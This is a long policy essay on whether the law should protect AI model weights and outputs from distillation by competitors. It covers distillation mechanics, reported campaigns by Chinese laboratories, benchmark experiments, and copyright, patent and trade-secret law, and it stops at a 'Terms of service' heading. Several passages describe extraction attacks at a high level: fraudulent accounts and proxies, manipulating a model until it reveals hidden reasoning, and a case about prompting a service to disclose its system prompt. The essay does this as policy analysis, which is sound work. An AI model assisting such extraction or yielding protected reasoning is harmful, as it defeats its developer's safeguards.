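# Should Model Outputs and Weights Receive Legal Protection Against Extraction by Competitors?

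## What it means to extract a model

Extraction means obtaining the capabilities of an AI model without its developer's consent. A rival can do this by taking the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model. It can also send the model a very large number of questions and train its own model on the answers. This second method requires no break-in and often takes only some dishonesty about who is asking. American developers have complained about this kind of copying since early 2025. By 2026 their complaints had raised the policy question of whether the law should give developers new rights over their models or the models' outputs, so that competitors cannot copy them so cheaply.

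### Weights, outputs and reasoning traces

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Given some text, the program uses the weights to calculate a probability for each word or word fragment (a token) that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The model's skill lies in its weights, which the developer sets through training. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, divides training into two phases. In pre-training, the model practises predicting the next token over much of the public internet. In post-training, the developer refines it by having it imitate very good solutions and by rewarding it when it solves hard problems. CNAS estimates that large training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the research group Epoch AI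 projects that they will cost more than a billion by 2027.

Anyone with a model's weights and suitable computers can run the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, which makes those models open-weight. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, or on those of a licensed cloud company, and sells access. Customers use a website, or connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), and receive outputs such as text, code or images. They can save or edit an output, post it online or pass it to someone else, usually without the developer knowing.

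Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text they produce while working through a problem before giving an answer. Traces are more useful than answers for training another model, so developers tend to hide them or show customers only a summary. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, a company post from September 2026, uses the term "protected reasoning" for the hidden traces.

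### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs or judgements of another, the teacher. A developer that wants to distil a closed model first writes prompts, often many thousands of variations on the kind of task the student should get better at, such as debugging a program or proving a theorem. It sends them to the teacher and stores each answer with its prompt, along with the reasoning trace if it can get one. Then it removes duplicates, refusals and mistakes. It can find some mistakes by running the code or checking the arithmetic.

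The developer then trains the student on the remaining pairs. For a prompt *x* and a teacher's answer with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the training procedure computes the loss −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁), where *p* is the probability the student currently gives to each token of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The procedure then adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce this loss, which makes the student more likely to write the teacher's answer. After enough examples, the student tends to respond to similar new prompts the way the teacher would.

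"Distillation" used to have a narrower meaning. Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that the traditional technique trained the student on the teacher's whole probability distribution. The student learned which word the teacher chose and how close the alternatives came, which gave it much more information per example than the text alone would. A company distilling its own model has access to those probabilities, while an outsider normally has only the text.

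The teacher can also score the student's attempts at a problem, and training then makes the student more likely to produce the kind of attempt that scored well. Developers call this reinforcement learning, and the teacher supplies the reward. CNAS explains that a strong teacher is worth having when answers are hard to judge, since almost any model can confirm that 1 + 2 = 3, but it takes a very capable one to judge whether a large program still works in every part after conversion to another programming language. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, reports that distillers also ask the teacher to explain its scores so that they can collect its criteria.

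When a teacher model grades a student model's answers, the student may receive only a score out of ten and never imitate any of the teacher's sentences. Anyone drafting a legal right over "outputs" would have to decide whether it covers such scores. A right that included them would cover something very slight, but without them it would miss an important part of extraction.

### A similar model and an identical one

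Distillation does not involve taking the teacher's weights. Someone who steals the weights has the teacher itself and can run it immediately, without training, with all its capabilities. Distillation produces a different model with its own weights, perhaps smaller or of another design, which behaves like the teacher on the tasks the prompts covered and less reliably so elsewhere. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the student's quality depends partly on how many outputs the distiller obtains and partly on how much computing power it can use for training. The size of the gain is disputed. The Forum worries that the student may acquire the teacher's capabilities without the safeguards that the teacher's developer built around them.

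The two kinds of copying also leave different evidence. A developer that suspects theft of its weights could in principle compare the files. A distilled model contains no part of the original, so proof of distillation has to come mainly from account records, network addresses and the pattern of the prompts. CNAS notes that American companies have invested heavily in protecting their weights from insiders and hackers, and that distillation bypasses all of those defences. Similarly, OpenAI said in its September post that the operators of the campaign it disrupted broke no encryption and compromised no database, but manipulated their interactions with the model until it reproduced the protected reasoning.

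### An ordinary practice

Developers on every side of the dispute also routinely use distillation to make models. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, acknowledges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that leading laboratories regularly distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. CNAS reports that Black Forest Labs, an image-generation company, distilled its premium model into smaller open-weight ones, that OpenAI has offered business customers tools for distilling its models, and that the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, used distillation techniques in building its open model Olmo 3. Sokhansanj quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, calling legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models.

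Competitors distil one another as well. On 30 April 2026, Elon Musk testified in Oakland, California, in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Questioned by OpenAI's lawyers, he conceded that his own AI company, xAI, had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026). TechRound, citing the New York Times, quotes him as saying, "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies." The admission about xAI is strong evidence because it did not help Musk in court. His claim about other companies is weaker evidence because it also served as an excuse, but Semafor also described the practice as common, though increasingly less accepted.

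Permission separates acceptable from unacceptable distillation. Unauthorised distillation breaches the teacher model's terms of service or evades limits on access to it. Officials and laboratories often call it "adversarial distillation", but their definitions differ. The Frontier Model Forum defines it by covert or indirect access and breach of the developer's terms, whoever the distiller is. CNAS reserves the phrase for extraction on behalf of a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction. An American rival that distilled Claude against Anthropic's terms could meet the Forum's definition but would not meet CNAS's. A statute based on the Forum's definition would protect developers from all competitors, while one based on CNAS's would protect them only from competitors tied to a foreign adversary, such as Chinese companies.

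### The February 2026 disclosure

The matter drew wide attention on 23 February 2026, when Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a prompt and its response. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. The prompts focused on Claude's greatest strengths, which were writing software, using tools and reasoning through long tasks. Some of DeepSeek's prompts had Claude score answers against a rubric.

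Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories bought it through proxy services that resell access from large pools of accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. A single prompt would look harmless, such as an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. Anthropic says it recognized the campaigns because variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It also reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

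These figures come from Anthropic, the injured party. Its post said it made its attributions from network addresses, request metadata and in some cases corroboration by other companies, but did not include the underlying records. None of the three laboratories had replied publicly when TechInformed, a technology news site, covered the story. In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, supported the accusation in a joint advisory on the mass distillation of American models by companies based in China. The advisory names six companies, including all three from February, and covers the GPT, Gemini and Grok models as well as Claude. The agencies still call distillation itself a legitimate and useful technique.

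The reported volumes have grown too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes campaigns by seven China-based laboratories since the first disclosure. It attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, roughly nine times the February total for all three laboratories. In July, Sokhansanj had suggested that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges might be little more than normal industry practice, and had seen no evidence that distillers were obtaining full hidden reasoning. Anthropic's September report challenges both points. It attributes over 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, and says that both DeepSeek and Moonshot had recovered reasoning traces that Anthropic meant to withhold. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, cites early evidence that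 new methods had cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent.

### Contract, conduct rule and exclusive right

Most of what Anthropic described in February involved a broken promise or a lie, and the law treats these differently. A contract binds only the people who agree to it, so a provider can enforce its terms of service against someone who opened an account but not against a stranger to the agreement. A conduct rule forbids a method, such as paying with stolen cards or using false credentials to get back in after a ban, whoever uses it and whether or not a contract exists. An exclusive right, such as a copyright or patent, lets its holder forbid anyone from using a thing in a certain way, including people who signed nothing and deceived nobody. How far any of these already covers weights, outputs or traces is a separate and fairly technical question.

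According to Anthropic's September report, the distillation data of SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, included transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, which SenseTime had bought from data vendors. A buyer that did only this would have no agreement with Anthropic and would have opened no false account. Anthropic might sue the intermediary that logged the conversations, if that intermediary had accepted its terms. But Anthropic would have no contract claim against the buyer, and a conduct rule would help only if it covered people who knowingly receive what others got by fraud. An exclusive right in outputs would apply to the buyer directly. Depending on its wording, it might also apply to developers that distil the buyer's model, since, as CNAS notes, once one Chinese laboratory has absorbed a capability, others can distil it from that laboratory's model.

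The exclusive right is the contested one of the three because it binds everyone. People paste model outputs into web pages, software and public datasets every day. A university group that trains a small model on such a dataset, or a company that gathers text from the web, uses those outputs without having dealt with the teacher model's developer, and often without knowing where the text came from. The right would bind them too, unless the legislature wrote an exception.

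Sokhansanj supports prosecuting false accounts and ban evasion but opposes new "quasi-IP rights" in outputs. His copyright objection is that treating outputs as the laboratory's property would let it control later uses of text it did not write. He also objects that the leading developers themselves trained on other people's writing, published research and open-source software, and that a right to stop others from learning in turn would concentrate the industry further. Developers can reply that distillation weakens the incentive to invest. Anthropic says it lets a competitor acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of independent development. If so, developers have less time to sell a new capability before rivals match it, and less reason to pay for the next training run. Sokhansanj does not think this sort of free-riding justifies excessive limits. The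 disagreement is largely about how much more investment an exclusive right would produce than contracts and conduct rules would.

His objections are much weaker against a right in the weights of closed models. Strangers have copies of a model's outputs because the developer sold them, but the developer never gives customers the weights. A stranger with a copy of the weights almost certainly got it through theft or a leak, so a ban on using it would catch few innocent people.

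## How much a competitor gains from extracted outputs

The case for a legal right in outputs depends partly on how much a competitor gains by training on them. If the gain is small, the right would prevent little harm, however unfair the copying looks. Researchers have not measured this gain directly for any frontier model. The available evidence consists of a rough price for the outputs, some experiments on particular models trained this way, and a Chinese model whose release was delayed after American developers tightened their defences.

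### What the outputs cost

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 involved 150 to 400 billion tokens. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he assumed that each of the 16 million exchanges with Claude held 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. If all of these were output tokens, they would have cost $2.25 million to $6 million at $15 per million, the list price of Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models at the time. At the $25 per million charged for the larger Opus models, they would have cost $3.75 million to $10 million.

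These figures leave out what the laboratories paid for input text, proxy services and staff. They may also overstate the output, since an exchange in a long coding session can include a lot of text that the customer sent. But even if the true cost were several times higher, it would still be low compared with that of a large training run, which CNAS puts at hundreds of millions of dollars. The price of the February outputs is between 1 and 3 per cent of the cost of a $200 million run.

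Later campaigns were probably more expensive. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026. Lambert's assumption about length would make that 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, worth roughly $23 million to $57 million at the Sonnet price. A company that paid anything like the list price would have done so deliberately.

A distiller still has to pre-train its own model, or start from someone else's open-weight one, and then pay for most of the later training, so these percentages don't measure its savings on the cost of a frontier model. The outputs replace only part of this work, chiefly the making of good training examples, which is itself expensive. Lambert reports that the Olmo 3 team used millions of hours of processor time to generate such data. He describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power, because a company that cannot get enough chips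 can pay to generate the data with another company's model. CNAS makes the same point about Chinese developers, who face American export controls on chips.

How much the February data could have contributed depends on what it is compared with. CNAS compares it with the examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune its reasoning model R1, a set that Epoch AI estimated at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS says the Claude tokens would exceed that by orders of magnitude even after division among the three laboratories, but Lambert's figures do not support this. On his figures, an equal third would be 8 to 21 times the R1 set, and the actual shares were far from equal. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would come to 20 to 50 times the R1 set, but DeepSeek's 150,000 would come to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens, which is less than the R1 set.

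A second comparison is Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, which held 20 billion tokens. Lambert thinks ten times as many would be very reasonable. By that standard, MiniMax collected enough to fill a large post-training dataset, but DeepSeek did not.

### Why imitation works better than it did

Early experiments gave developers little reason to worry. For their 2023 paper *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models picked up ChatGPT's fluent, confident manner but gained much less in ability. When the researchers increased the training data from 25 million to 150 million tokens, a model with 13 billion parameters (weights) barely improved on tests of general knowledge, programming and school mathematics.

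Even Lambert's lower estimate for the February campaigns is a thousand times larger than the biggest dataset in that experiment. The 2023 student models also saw mostly finished answers, whereas a reasoning trace includes the working, so a student model can learn how to get from a problem to its solution.

The largest change is that imitation also makes later reinforcement learning more efficient. Developers now put their models through long periods of this training, and a model learns nothing from problems it never solves. For example, if a student model solves a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 attempts, it needs about 10,000 attempts on average for each success it can learn from. If imitating a stronger model raises its success rate to one in ten, it needs only about ten. The developer saves nearly all the computing it would have spent on failures, and the student can keep improving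 through its own attempts. CNAS describes a cycle in which better fine-tuning lets a model solve more problems during reinforcement learning, and the resulting skills can feed into the next round of pre-training.

The same mechanism limits what distillation can do. In a second 2026 article, *How distillation is used today*, Lambert argues that outputs are useful mainly for the first round of fine-tuning, particularly when a developer enters a field where it is far behind. His example is a physics benchmark on which American laboratories have a large lead. Even there, the developer must then go through a long process of generating more data, filtering it and running reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the student model must learn from its own attempts, and producing them takes up most of the computing. Lambert expects distillation to account for less of a model's final performance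 as reinforcement learning accounts for more.

He also doubts that Chinese laboratories gain much by using the strongest American models as graders during reinforcement learning. He says such grading is messy and the best models are too expensive for it. CNAS, by contrast, treats grading as one of four main methods of extraction. Neither has published a measurement of its effect.

A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. Lambert reports that teams building fully open models have found it very hard to update their methods to use the strongest teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works best. Some teachers' outputs even make a student worse. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay that disputes the importance of distillation to Chinese progress, accepts that outputs from a frontier model are an efficient way to start a student on reasoning,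 but denies that they are the main source of improvement. Lambert has built models this way, which gives his view some weight, but he has no inside access to the training runs in question.

### What the experiments measured

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, published in April 2026, lists three ways for a lab with little computing power to keep up. It can find better algorithms and data sooner than its rivals, reproduce their innovations, or train on their models' outputs. By this account, only the first gives it a chance of getting ahead, while the other two mainly help it catch up. Lambert mentions a partial exception. Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, which he credits largely to good distillation from Opus. But Anthropic was distilling its own model, with access that no competitor would have.

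According to CNAS, Epoch AI has also tested publicly available distilled models and found that distillation meaningfully improved their performance on specific benchmarks, though CNAS calls these measurements limited. They are good evidence that distillation now transfers ability, contrary to the 2023 result, but weaker evidence of how much a large Chinese laboratory would gain, since it already has strong models and training methods of its own.

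OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, posted on 20 November 2026, describes the most detailed experiment, which tested how much OpenAI gains by hiding its models' reasoning. A teacher model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra carried out programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. Two student models, both starting from the same model, then learned from the teacher's reasoning, one from the summaries that customers can see and the other from the full traces. Both then received light reinforcement learning.

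OpenAI tested the students on two cybersecurity benchmarks. One of them, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as web browsers. OpenAI also varied how many tokens the students could use for reasoning, up to about 520,000. The scores below are from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post.

| Benchmark and stage | Reasoning limit | Student given summaries | Student given full traces |
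|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | Maximum | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning | Maximum | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning | About 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | Maximum | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after reinforcement learning | Maximum | 30.6% | 38.4% |

At the maximum reasoning limit, the student trained on full traces scored about eight to ten points higher after reinforcement learning than the student trained on summaries. OpenAI concluded that protecting traces does reduce the transfer of capabilities. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, however, the summary student did better on ExploitBench. At the maximum limit, reinforcement learning widened the gap on ExploitBench from about six points to ten but narrowed it on SEC-bench Pro from about twelve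 points to eight. The summary student's score on SEC-bench Pro was almost zero before reinforcement learning and about four-fifths of the other student's score afterward.

Both students learned from the teacher, so the experiment measures only what full traces add to summaries. Measuring a competitor's total gain from distillation would require a third student that learned from neither. OpenAI also gave its student complete traces, whereas a real distiller would have to obtain them and might get damaged or partial ones. OpenAI has an interest in the result, since in the same post it supported legislation that would let the US government identify and sanction foreign actors who extract capabilities.

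Two months earlier, academic researchers had reached a less reassuring conclusion about hidden traces. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that, once student models went on to reinforcement learning, data easily available to ordinary customers improved their reasoning as much as full hidden traces did. The two results may differ because the models, tasks and amounts of further training differed. If this finding also holds for frontier models, a law protecting only hidden reasoning would leave a distiller most of what it needs. A law protecting visible outputs would reach further, but it would also affect many more people who have done nothing underhand.

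### The delay to GLM-5.5

A delayed model release offers some evidence from outside the laboratory. The Chinese developer Z.AI, or Zhipu AI, planned to release a new flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but had not done so by 26 November, according to two anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One of them said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay. Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

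The dates are consistent with this. OpenAI sharply increased its account closures over the summer, to between thousands and tens of thousands a week, and Anthropic announced its more effective defences on 12 October. OpenAI's strongest defences came too late to explain much of the delay, because GPT-6.2 Astra was not released until 17 November. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract the reasoning behind an earlier answer succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra's original defences and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

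Two days after that, a separate new American rule took effect, requiring licences for Chinese companies to access large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The source said that Z.AI had still hoped to finish training and release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but that the rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule therefore contributed little to the missed November date, unless overseas data centres had already begun turning Chinese customers away. It would be a major cause of any delay beyond December.

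The same article reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Distillation safeguards have had a smaller reported effect so far, accounting for part of a delay of one or two months at a single company.

On 23 November, Z.AI also released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters, and GLM-5.5 was to have about three trillion. If the company is right, losing some of its distillation data set Z.AI back less than the missed date suggests.

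This evidence is one person's account of one company, and there is no way to observe how Z.AI would have done had it kept its access. Unlike the experiments, though, it concerns a real frontier project. It also shows technical defences slowing a competitor without any new legal right. Such a right would help only against extraction that the defences fail to stop.

### The dispute over the size of the gain

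CNAS thinks the gain is large, mainly because the companies keep running distillation campaigns. It regards these campaigns as large investments by companies competing in one of China's harshest markets. If distillation were not worth the investment, CNAS says, "it would be a remarkable strategic error."

This is a reasonable argument that the companies gain something, but it does not establish how much. At a few million dollars, the outputs could be worth buying even if they improved a model only slightly. Alibaba's much larger campaign is better evidence because it probably cost more, though a large technology company might still spend that much on a modest improvement.

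CNAS also cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who has written that Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts", and Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer, who appeared to confirm in an interview that distillation is widespread. CNAS adds that China's industry for supplying expert-made training data is less developed than America's, which suggests that Chinese developers get such data elsewhere. These points make heavy use of distillation more likely, but they are much weaker evidence of how good the models would be without it.

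CNAS acknowledges that the gain from distillation is hard to measure. A clean test would train a Chinese developer's baseline model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. Analysts do not have the baseline model, the developer's own training data or the distilled data, which is scattered across several American companies' records. Even with all three, the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The result might also soon be out of date. CNAS points out that using an American model to grade problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve probably has a very different effect from using it on problems that take 10 million.

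Chinese models come closer to American ones on tests of programming and science than on abstract puzzles such as the ARC-AGI benchmark. This could be because programming skill is easier to distil, or because Chinese developers put their limited computing power into skills that customers pay for. CNAS accepts that outsiders cannot tell the two explanations apart, so comparing finished models does not show how much a competitor gained from distillation.

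Sokhansanj argues for caution because DeepSeek had made by far the fewest exchanges with Claude in the February figures, yet its models were among China's strongest. Lambert expected those exchanges to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model and guessed that a small team had made them. DeepSeek's case counts against the idea that a Chinese laboratory needs mass distillation from Claude to be competitive.

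But the comparison covers three companies that differ in talent, computing power and much else, and DeepSeek might have been stronger with more data. The February figures also covered only the traffic Anthropic had detected on its own model. At Lambert's rate, the 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic later attributed to DeepSeek would come to 120 to 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek is no longer an example of a laboratory that barely distils, although its earlier success still shows that a laboratory can do well with little help from Claude.

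Sokhansanj wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to investigate before Congress adopts stronger measures. Among other things, he suggests testing whether distillation materially improves dangerous capabilities and whether open-weight models would provide the same benefit. The answer to the second question also affects how useful a right in outputs would be. Lambert thinks open models may be easier to distil from. If a competitor could get most of the same improvement from an open-weight teacher, a right over the outputs of closed models would prevent much less of the loss than one would expect from the volume of copying.

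## What existing law already protects

A new right over outputs or weights would add something only where a developer has no good claim already. Existing claims come from copyright, patent, trade-secret, contract and computer-fraud law, mostly in the United States, because most developers that complain of extraction are American. These laws protect weights fairly well while the developer keeps them secret, but they leave wide gaps in the protection of outputs, except against people who lie to get access.

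### Copyright in outputs

Copyright lets an author stop others from copying an original work, so a developer that wanted to use it against distillation would first need to show that its model's outputs have an author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture and named the AI system that made it, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The US Copyright Office refused. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal because the Copyright Act requires a human author. The judges pointed to provisions that don't make sense for a machine. Under the Act, authors own property, sign transfers and leave their rights to widows and children, and copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years.

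Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had made and used the system, an argument a developer would want to make about its own model. The judges did not consider it because Thaler had waived it in the earlier proceedings. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear his case. It can still take up human authorship in a later case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026).

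The developer's claim to be the author of its model's outputs looks weak given how the U.S. Copyright Office treats users. The Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concluded that writing prompts does not give a person enough control over the result to be its author. The Office tried a long prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The system chose the cat's breed and pose, and added a human hand, which the prompt had not requested, to hold the newspaper. Running the same prompt again produced a very different picture. The Office compared revising a prompt to rolling the dice again, and did not count choosing the best result as authorship either. A user at least has a particular picture in mind, whereas a developer does not know what its customers will ask for. Training does shape a model's general style, but copyright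 does not protect a style of writing.

People keep copyright in their own work where it remains visible in an output, and they gain copyright in any creative edits or arrangements they make to the output. These rights usually belong to the customer. If a programmer pastes in a long program and asks the model to repair one function, the programmer still owns the rest. The transcripts that SenseTime allegedly bought from data vendors may therefore include work that belongs to Anthropic's customers, even if Anthropic has no copyright in Claude's replies.

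Developers have also given away whatever copyright they might have had in model outputs. OpenAI's terms assign to the customer any rights the company holds in an output, and Anthropic's commercial terms do much the same. They could change this for new customers, but few businesses would want to build products on code that their supplier owned.

Even if a court found copyright in outputs, the distiller could plead fair use, an American defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. It would need a defence because it has to store the teacher's text word for word to train on it. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* (2026) argues that distillation "copies behaviour, not text", which may be true of the finished student model but not of the training process. In 2025, federal judges in California accepted fair use as a defence for training language models on books in *Bartz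 v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, although the *Kadrey* judge stressed that the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to their market.

A Delaware judge rejected the defence the same year in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross, a start-up, had trained a legal-research tool on summaries of cases from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service, and the judge ruled against it mainly because it was building a substitute for Westlaw. The Third Circuit has since ruled against Ross too. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in such cases almost immediately. A company that distils Claude to compete with Claude is also building a substitute. But a developer that won on this ground would help create a precedent that authors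 and publishers could use against the developer's own training.

Some countries protect computer-generated works that have no human author. A 1988 British statute does so for 50 years and treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author. The U.S. Copyright Office notes similar provisions in Hong Kong, India and New Zealand, but says it is unclear how any of them applies to generative AI. Either the developer who trained the model or the customer who wrote the prompt could claim to have made the arrangements. The UK government consulted on the British rule again in December 2024. In 2023, the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an image made with the Stable Diffusion model, but gave it to the user, who had chosen more than 150 prompts and then adjusted the result. Most EU member states have said that an output needs significant human input for copyright.

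### Patents on distillation

A patent protects an invention's function and binds people who never agreed to anything, so it avoids two of the difficulties with copyright and contract. *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, by Hulse, Newby and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick, calls patents a possible "silver bullet". It suggests that a developer could patent the process of running a new kind of teacher model, generating outputs from it and training a student model on them. The developer might also claim the student itself as the product of that process. The paper cites a study in which courts granted permanent injunctions in about four in five patent suits between competitors that ended in a finding of infringement.

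Patent protection would be difficult to get because researchers published the basic technique of distillation about a decade ago, so the novelty would have to lie in the teacher model. Monash Lens points out that a company cannot both patent an invention and keep it secret, so the developer would have to disclose publicly what was new about its teacher. Those details are often the ones a leading developer most wants to hide.

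Infringement is also hard to prove, because the distiller trains the student on its own computers. Hulse and colleagues suggest that, if the technology becomes reliable enough, developers could add watermarks, hidden patterns in a teacher's outputs that would show up in a student trained on them. American courts also generally require one party to be responsible for every step of a patented process. Because the teacher runs on the developer's servers, a distiller would argue that the developer itself had performed most of the steps. American patents do not cover training in China, though they may cover some of the resulting products when a company imports them into the United States. Sokhansanj notes that the leading laboratories have not claimed that distillation infringes their patents.

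### Trade secrets and the answers customers see

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a trade secret is information that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret and that is valuable because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out. The owner can sue someone who acquires it by improper means, which include theft, bribery and misrepresentation. The Act expressly allows reverse engineering, so a company may buy a rival's product, take it apart to learn how it works and build a competing one.

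A model's answers fit the definition of a trade secret poorly because anyone with an account can obtain them. Developers can reply that the secret is the model's ability as a whole, which they never hand over. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, by a litigator at the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, sets out this argument. A buyer who takes apart a machine has received the whole machine, whereas a distiller extracts something the owner offered only through controlled access. No published decision has settled whether distillation should be treated like taking apart a purchased machine.

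The closest precedent is *Compulife Software v. Newman*. Compulife offered life-insurance quotes on a public website, drawing on its own database of insurers' rates. Its competitors had a bot collect more than 43 million quotes in four days and used the data on their own sites. Compulife had no limit on the number of quotes and no user agreement at the time. In 2020, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the collection as a whole could be a trade secret even though every quote in it was public. It reasoned that taking quotes by hand would probably be lawful, but "a robot can collect more quotes than any human practicably could". It sent the case back to the trial court, which found for Compulife. The Eleventh Circuit upheld that finding in August 2024, as Proskauer's *Court Rules That Scraping of Public Data by Competitor Constitutes Trade Secret Misappropriation* (2024)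 reports.

Sokhansanj treats *Compulife* as the outer limit of trade-secret law and says only that the court let the claim proceed, but the 2024 ruling makes it a stronger precedent than that. Beck Reed Riden thinks a court could easily apply it to distillation. The volumes are large enough, and AI developers, unlike Compulife, forbid the practice in their terms. McCarthy (2020) criticizes the earlier ruling in *A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring*, calling it the first federal appeals decision in more than half a decade to expand companies' liability for scraping websites. He contrasts it with *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, in which another appeals court had limited such liability under computer-fraud law.

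Distillation also differs from Compulife's case because the bot there copied a large part of a database that already existed. A model has no store of finished answers, so a distiller creates a new collection instead of reconstructing a hidden one. The court's point about robots is also hard to apply to an API, which exists so that customers' software can send requests in bulk. A developer that sells tokens by the million can hardly object to volume alone. It has a better argument against customers who used false identities, since the Act lists misrepresentation as an improper means.

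Hidden reasoning traces are more promising for a trade-secret claim. Sokhansanj accepts that the case would be different if distillers could obtain full non-public reasoning, and Anthropic has since accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of recovering hidden traces. Developers withhold traces from every customer and spend money defending them, which a court would look for as reasonable measures to protect secrecy. The owner would still have to prove that the traces are valuable because they are secret. A defendant could cite Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, who found that ordinary data improves a student just as much once it goes through reinforcement learning.

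One company has already sued over jailbreaking, the use of prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. Sokhansanj reports that observers thought the trade-secret claim highly questionable and that the parties settled before a court reached the merits. He does not name the case, but his description fits *OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical*, filed in Massachusetts in 2025. OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for doctors, accused its rival Pathway of using someone else's professional credentials to access the service and prompt it to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions that guide its answers. These instructions resemble an ordinary trade secret more than the model's answers do, because people at the company wrote them and kept them private. If the trade-secret claim over the instructions was doubtful, a claim over answers that users can see would be more doubtful.

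The Act also covers some people who took no part in the extraction, if they knew or had reason to know that someone had obtained the secret improperly. Beck Reed Riden gives the example of a start-up that builds its product on an open-weight model and later learns that the model's makers had distilled it from a closed one. It is unclear when such a company has reason to know, particularly once newspapers have reported the accusation.

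European law is similar but gives contracts a larger role. The EU Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 allows anyone to learn a secret by observing, studying, disassembling or testing a publicly available product. They may do the same with a product lawfully in their possession, unless they have a valid legal duty not to. If a court decided that a model was not publicly available, it could treat a ban on distillation in the developer's terms as such a duty. A claim against a buyer of transcripts, who signed no terms, would depend on what the buyer knew about the vendor.

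### Terms of service

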